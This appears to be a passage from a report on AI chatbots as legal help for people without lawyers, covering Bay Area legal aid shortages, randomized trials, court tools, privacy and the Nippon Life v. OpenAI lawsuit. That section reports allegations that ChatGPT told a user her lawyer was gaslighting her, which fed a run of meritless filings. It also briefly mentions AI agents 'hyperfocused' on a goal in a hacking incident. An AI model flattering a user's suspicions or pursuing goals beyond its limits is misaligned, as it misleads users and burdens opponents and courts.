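Small claims plaintiffs in Santa Clara can also turn to a separate Small Claims Advisor, according to the county Superior Court's *Free & Low-Cost Legal Help*. The court also recommends having a lawyer look over forms before filing, and describes "limited scope" representation, in which a lawyer handles only part of a case. Two hours of review at $400 an hour would cost the tenant $800, or 5% of her claim. She should bring the draft and a short list of questions. Davies says clients sometimes send 20 pages of AI research when they have one question, and pay for the time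 a lawyer spends checking those pages.

Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Do-It-Yourself Resources* (2026) lists free legal advice clinics called Lawyers in the Library, as well as legal aid groups for housing, consumer and employment problems. But these groups have to ration their services. Bay Area Housing Finance Authority's *Tenant Legal Services in the Nine-County Bay Area* (2025) surveyed the region's main legal aid providers for tenants:

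| | Santa Clara | San Francisco | Nine counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction filings per legal aid attorney, 2023–24 | 480 | Close to the manageable 40–50 | 166 |
| Eviction defense attorneys | Fewer than 10 | 41.5 | Not given |
| Main city's funding, 2024–25 | $655,000 (San José) | $21 million | Not applicable |

Santa Clara would need nearly ten times as many legal aid lawyers to represent every tenant facing eviction, assuming each lawyer took 50 cases. Across the region, 73% of the roughly 20,810 households that received help in 2023 got only a consultation or other brief service. Providers devoted 68% of their services to people with an active eviction case. A tenant who has already moved out and is seeking money is a low priority, and may get a referral or no help.

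Immigration status can also affect who gets help. Three of the region's providers take money from the federal Legal Services Corporation, which generally prevents them from helping undocumented residents. Every group that defends tenants against eviction in Napa and Solano counties takes this money. Santa Clara and San Francisco each have at least one group that can help undocumented tenants.

San Francisco is the only place in the region that guarantees tenants a lawyer in eviction cases. The program has no income limit, but 83% of its clients had extremely low incomes, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *All about the right to counsel for tenants in San Francisco*. Among tenants with full representation from March 2020 to December 2021, 59% stayed in their homes. It is hard to know how many would have stayed anyway, because there was no comparison group and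 pandemic rules limited evictions during that period. The program is under strain. Hoodline (2026) puts its funding at roughly $17 million and reports that sheriff's lockouts rose from 804 in 2023 to 924 in 2025.

California also pays for lawyers in some civil cases through the Sargent Shriver Civil Counsel Act. The Judicial Council of California's *Sargent Shriver Civil Counsel Act Evaluation* (2020) covers the pilot projects funded by the act, which serve low-income people in a few kinds of cases, such as evictions and child custody disputes. Their housing work is mainly eviction defense, so they would not take on the tenant's lawsuit.

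#### Advice on chatbots

Courts accept that the public will use chatbots, and mostly warn people to be careful. A California Courts leaflet suggests using AI to organize your thoughts before talking to a lawyer, and warns that it can mistranslate legal words. The Arizona Court of Appeals goes further in *Things to Know About Using Artificial Intelligence ("AI")*, which tells people to use AI for understanding but not to make legal arguments or plan strategy. That is sensible advice for someone with a lawyer, but a tenant who has to oppose a demurrer alone must make legal arguments, and she may have no better help than AI.

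### What trials of legal help have found

Lawyers tend to take stronger cases, so comparing people who have lawyers with those who don't can make lawyers look more useful than they are. Researchers can avoid this problem by offering help at random. *The New Pro Se* cites two such trials among the reasons some scholars doubt that superficial help does much good.

In a study published in 2013, James Greiner, Cassandra Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy followed 129 tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court. All the tenants could get limited help, mainly instruction and assistance with court forms, and the researchers randomly chose some to be offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. Their average net financial gain was 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months' for the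 others.

Greiner and Pattanayak's other trial, from 2012, had a different result. Harvard law students offered to represent randomly selected people in appeals over unemployment benefits. Those with an offer won 76% of the time and those without one 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. Cases with an offer also took about two weeks longer. A likely reason for the different result is that the judge in an unemployment appeal asks most of the questions, while a tenant in an ordinary court has to know what to raise.

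A chatbot's help most closely resembles the limited help that tenants received in the Massachusetts eviction trial. It could be better, since a chatbot answers questions at any hour and drafts whole documents, or worse, since those tenants could ask trained people. No one appears to have published a randomized trial that gave members of the public a chatbot for their own civil cases and tracked the results.

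These trials suggest that AI would help the tenant most in small claims court, where the judge asks the questions and the landlord can't bring a lawyer. She also wouldn't face a demurrer there, and she could ask a free advisor to check what the chatbot told her.

### General chatbots and court tools

Courts had software for self-represented litigants long before ChatGPT. The Judicial Council of California's *Programs for Self-Represented Litigants* (2023) describes programs that use a litigant's answers to a series of questions to fill in the right forms for small claims, evictions, divorces, restraining orders and other matters. These programs can't invent court decisions, and they can prompt users for any date a form requires, but they can only handle situations their designers anticipated.

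A general chatbot can respond to almost any story but may apply the wrong state's law or fail to ask for the date. Some newer tools try to combine the two approaches. According to Stanford Law School, its Legal Design Lab is exploring AI that would ask a tenant about her situation, identify possible defenses and produce the official answer form for an eviction case. Courtroom5, a company that serves people without lawyers, says it offers a free app inside ChatGPT with guidance for all 50 states (Ebron, 2026, *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court*). But a tool's ability to explain procedure doesn't prove that its users do better in court.

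Courts are also starting to offer chatbots. Nevada has one for family and probate cases, and *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026) examined it for the state's court administration. NCSC's *How to talk to your court users about AI* advises court staff to direct people to trusted sources such as official forms and local self-help chatbots. An official chatbot can stick to one state's rules and link to the right form, but a court that can't give legal advice probably won't let its chatbot tell the tenant whether to sue.

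Stanford HAI reports that David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, would rather have courts provide tools than rely on a private market. He says courts could build their own or make it easier for companies to serve litigants. Most courts lack the technical staff to do the building themselves. Companies face restrictions on who may provide legal services, and the country's 14,000 local court jurisdictions don't share a standard technical system. A company that built a tool for Santa Clara might have to rework much of it for another county.

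### People who never answer

Many poor people come to court because a landlord or debt collector has sued them. They need to answer a complaint rather than write one, and many lose because they never respond. In Los Angeles County, more than half of tenants in 2023 eviction cases filed no answer, and about a third of cases ended in default judgments, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). Nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants.

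The Bay Area Housing Finance Authority's *Evictions in the Nine-County Bay Area* (2025) found eviction default rates of 30% to 50% in nearly every county. In San Francisco, 45% of tenants had lawyers, compared with 96% of landlords. In neighboring San Mateo County, only 4% of tenants did. San Francisco's right to counsel evidently helps many more tenants get a lawyer, but many still go without one.

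AI could be very useful to these defendants because the help they need is often simple. California gives a tenant ten court days to answer an eviction suit. A chatbot could prevent a default by explaining what the papers are, giving the deadline and pointing to the answer form. The Santa Clara and San Francisco self-help centers also assist with evictions, but neither lists consumer debt among its cases, so someone sued over an old credit card may have more reason to turn to a chatbot.

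AI can only help people who open their court papers and ask for help. Even free lawyers can't reach everyone. In New York City, tenants must appear in court to get a free lawyer, and only about half appear, according to Law360's *NYC Eviction Counsel Program Struggles To Meet Its Goals*.

Chatbots may not reach many of the people who get no other help. In a JUSTICE survey in Britain, they mostly added to the help of people who were already looking for it. The survey covered 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. About 16% of those 1,428 had used a chatbot for help. The rate was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, and users were more likely than others to be male and employed. Only 6% relied on AI alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for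 everyone else. Chatbot users were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%) but more likely to have used an advice service.

Courts can protect some defendants who don't respond to a lawsuit. A plaintiff seeking a default judgment must meet legal requirements, such as serving the papers properly, and a busy court may overlook a mistake. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks a case file against each requirement and cites the relevant documents for a human reviewer. On the requirements that took the most searching, reviewers made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time with the assistant than without it. The average gain across requirements was smaller.

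Stanford and the Los Angeles court plan to test a version of this assistant in practice, along with a tool that refers people to legal help and an online system for resolving disputes. They are already running a randomized trial of clearer eviction notices with text reminders and free online access to court documents. A text reminder may help someone about to miss a deadline more than a better drafting tool would.

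### Privacy and responsibility

Attorney-client privilege usually lets a client refuse to tell the other side what she and her lawyer discussed. A chatbot isn't a lawyer, so the tenant shouldn't count on that protection. If the landlord's lawyer demands her chats, she might have to hand over one in which she says she noticed the leak three weeks before reporting it. A different rule protects some material that people prepare for a lawsuit. She could argue that it covers her drafts and questions, but the law on this is unsettled.

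The company behind the chatbot may also have access to her chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Those claims are unproven. California Courts advises people not to give AI tools personal or private information, but that advice is hard to follow when the case is about private facts. The tenant can at least leave out names, account numbers and anything she would not want the landlord to read.

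A lawyer also owes a client competence, loyalty and confidentiality. If the tenant's lawyer missed the deadline for her furniture claim, she could complain to the State Bar or sue for malpractice. She has no such remedy against a chatbot. One question in an Illinois lawsuit is whether a chatbot's maker could be liable in some other way.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The plaintiff in this lawsuit is an insurance company that had to defend itself against a ChatGPT user. According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Nippon Life alleges that:

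1. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release.
2. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release prevented her from reopening the case.
3. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and its answer said he was.
4. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

She went on to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and started a new lawsuit after the judge turned her down, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon counts more than 60 filings, including one with a fabricated citation.

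Nippon sued OpenAI on March 4, 2026, according to *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026). Nippon accuses the company of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practicing law without a license. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI also argues that a program that predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for the product because it trained and sells it, and that OpenAI knew about the chats through its monitoring. Nippon also cites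 OpenAI's description of AI agents in a separate hacking incident as "hyperfocused" on their goal. This is weak evidence about Dela Torre's case, since a model can pursue the goal of a test without its maker wanting to break up an insurance settlement. The case was still pending in October 2026.

The hardest question is whether OpenAI practiced law without a license, as Nippon claims. People may represent themselves, but Kalish notes that an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. Illinois has one statute on unlicensed individuals and another that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the second the obvious fit, but Nippon sued under the first. So even if OpenAI wins, the judge may not decide whether the corporate ban covers chatbots.

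The decision would not bind California's courts, but it could affect what chatbots do everywhere. If Nippon wins, AI companies might stop their products from drafting court papers, which would hurt people without lawyers far more than people with them. If OpenAI wins, companies will have less legal reason to prevent bad advice. Lawmakers could instead require clear warnings and make companies liable for specific harms, while still allowing chatbots to draft court papers. New York legislators have advanced a narrower bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue.

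### The cost to the other side

Most American litigants pay their own lawyers even when they win, so an AI-drafted complaint that costs almost nothing to write can be expensive to answer. Nippon is claiming $300,000 in damages, which it says it spent responding to Dela Torre's filings, according to the Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), mortgage companies' lawyers also describe a wave of suits by people without lawyers that contain fabricated citations and long-debunked arguments. Both accounts come from the side that had to respond to the filings, but the costs are real.

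An insurer can absorb these costs more easily than an individual can. Suppose the tenant's landlord is a retired teacher who rents out one apartment, and the tenant's suit has no merit. If the landlord's lawyer spends ten hours on a successful demurrer at $400 an hour, the landlord pays $4,370 including the court fee. He would save money by paying the tenant $3,000 to drop the case. A restaurant owner facing a baseless suit from a former employee is in a similar position. Defendants can also use AI to cut their costs, but they still have to check every claim and citation.

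Irrelevant AI filings also hurt other litigants, because judges have limited time. A judge who reads 60 pointless pages has less time for a tenant facing eviction. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts can't give "an unlimited audience" to such filings and described the problem as one of access to justice.

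### The case for AI as legal help

The argument for AI is that free legal help is so scarce that a chatbot can be worth using even if it doesn't match a good lawyer. A Santa Clara tenant facing eviction competes with hundreds of others for each legal aid lawyer, and a person suing for a deposit may find no one to help. A chatbot costs little or nothing, is available outside office hours, and can explain the same paragraph as many times as the person needs.

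AI can also narrow the gap between landlords and debt collectors, who already have lawyers, templates and experience, and the people they sue, who often don't understand the papers. Some people have used it to win. Lynn White, who was behind on payments for her mobile home in Long Beach, lost her eviction case with a court-appointed lawyer. She handled the appeal herself, using ChatGPT and Perplexity to examine the judge's decisions, research cases and draft her responses. She overturned the eviction and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent, according to The Independent. Her case doesn't show how often AI works, but she might not have appealed without it.

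Burdens on courts and defendants do not justify keeping people with valid claims out of court. Courts can dismiss weak suits early and penalize abuse. Before AI, the difficulty of drafting a complaint discouraged people with strong claims as well as weak ones.

### The case against it

The case against AI is that a document is only one part of what a lawyer provides. In the Massachusetts eviction trial, tenants who got help with their forms did much worse than those offered a lawyer for the whole case. A chatbot may help more people get into court without giving them the evidence, judgment or advocacy they need there. Federal plaintiffs without lawyers still almost never win outright.

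AI could also widen the imbalance. Debt collectors can use it to file thousands of suits more cheaply, and many of the people they sue will never use a chatbot. If the number of suits doubles and the same share of defendants fail to respond, twice as many people will lose by default. The users who benefit most may be those with the education and confidence to question a chatbot's answers, who already had the best chance of managing without a lawyer.

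Finally, nobody takes professional responsibility for a chatbot's advice, and much of the harm from mistakes falls on users and their opponents. If politicians treat free chatbots as a substitute for legal aid, people who need someone to speak for them could end up with less help than they have now. Recommending a chatbot would be much cheaper for San José than paying for the dozens of additional lawyers its tenants need.
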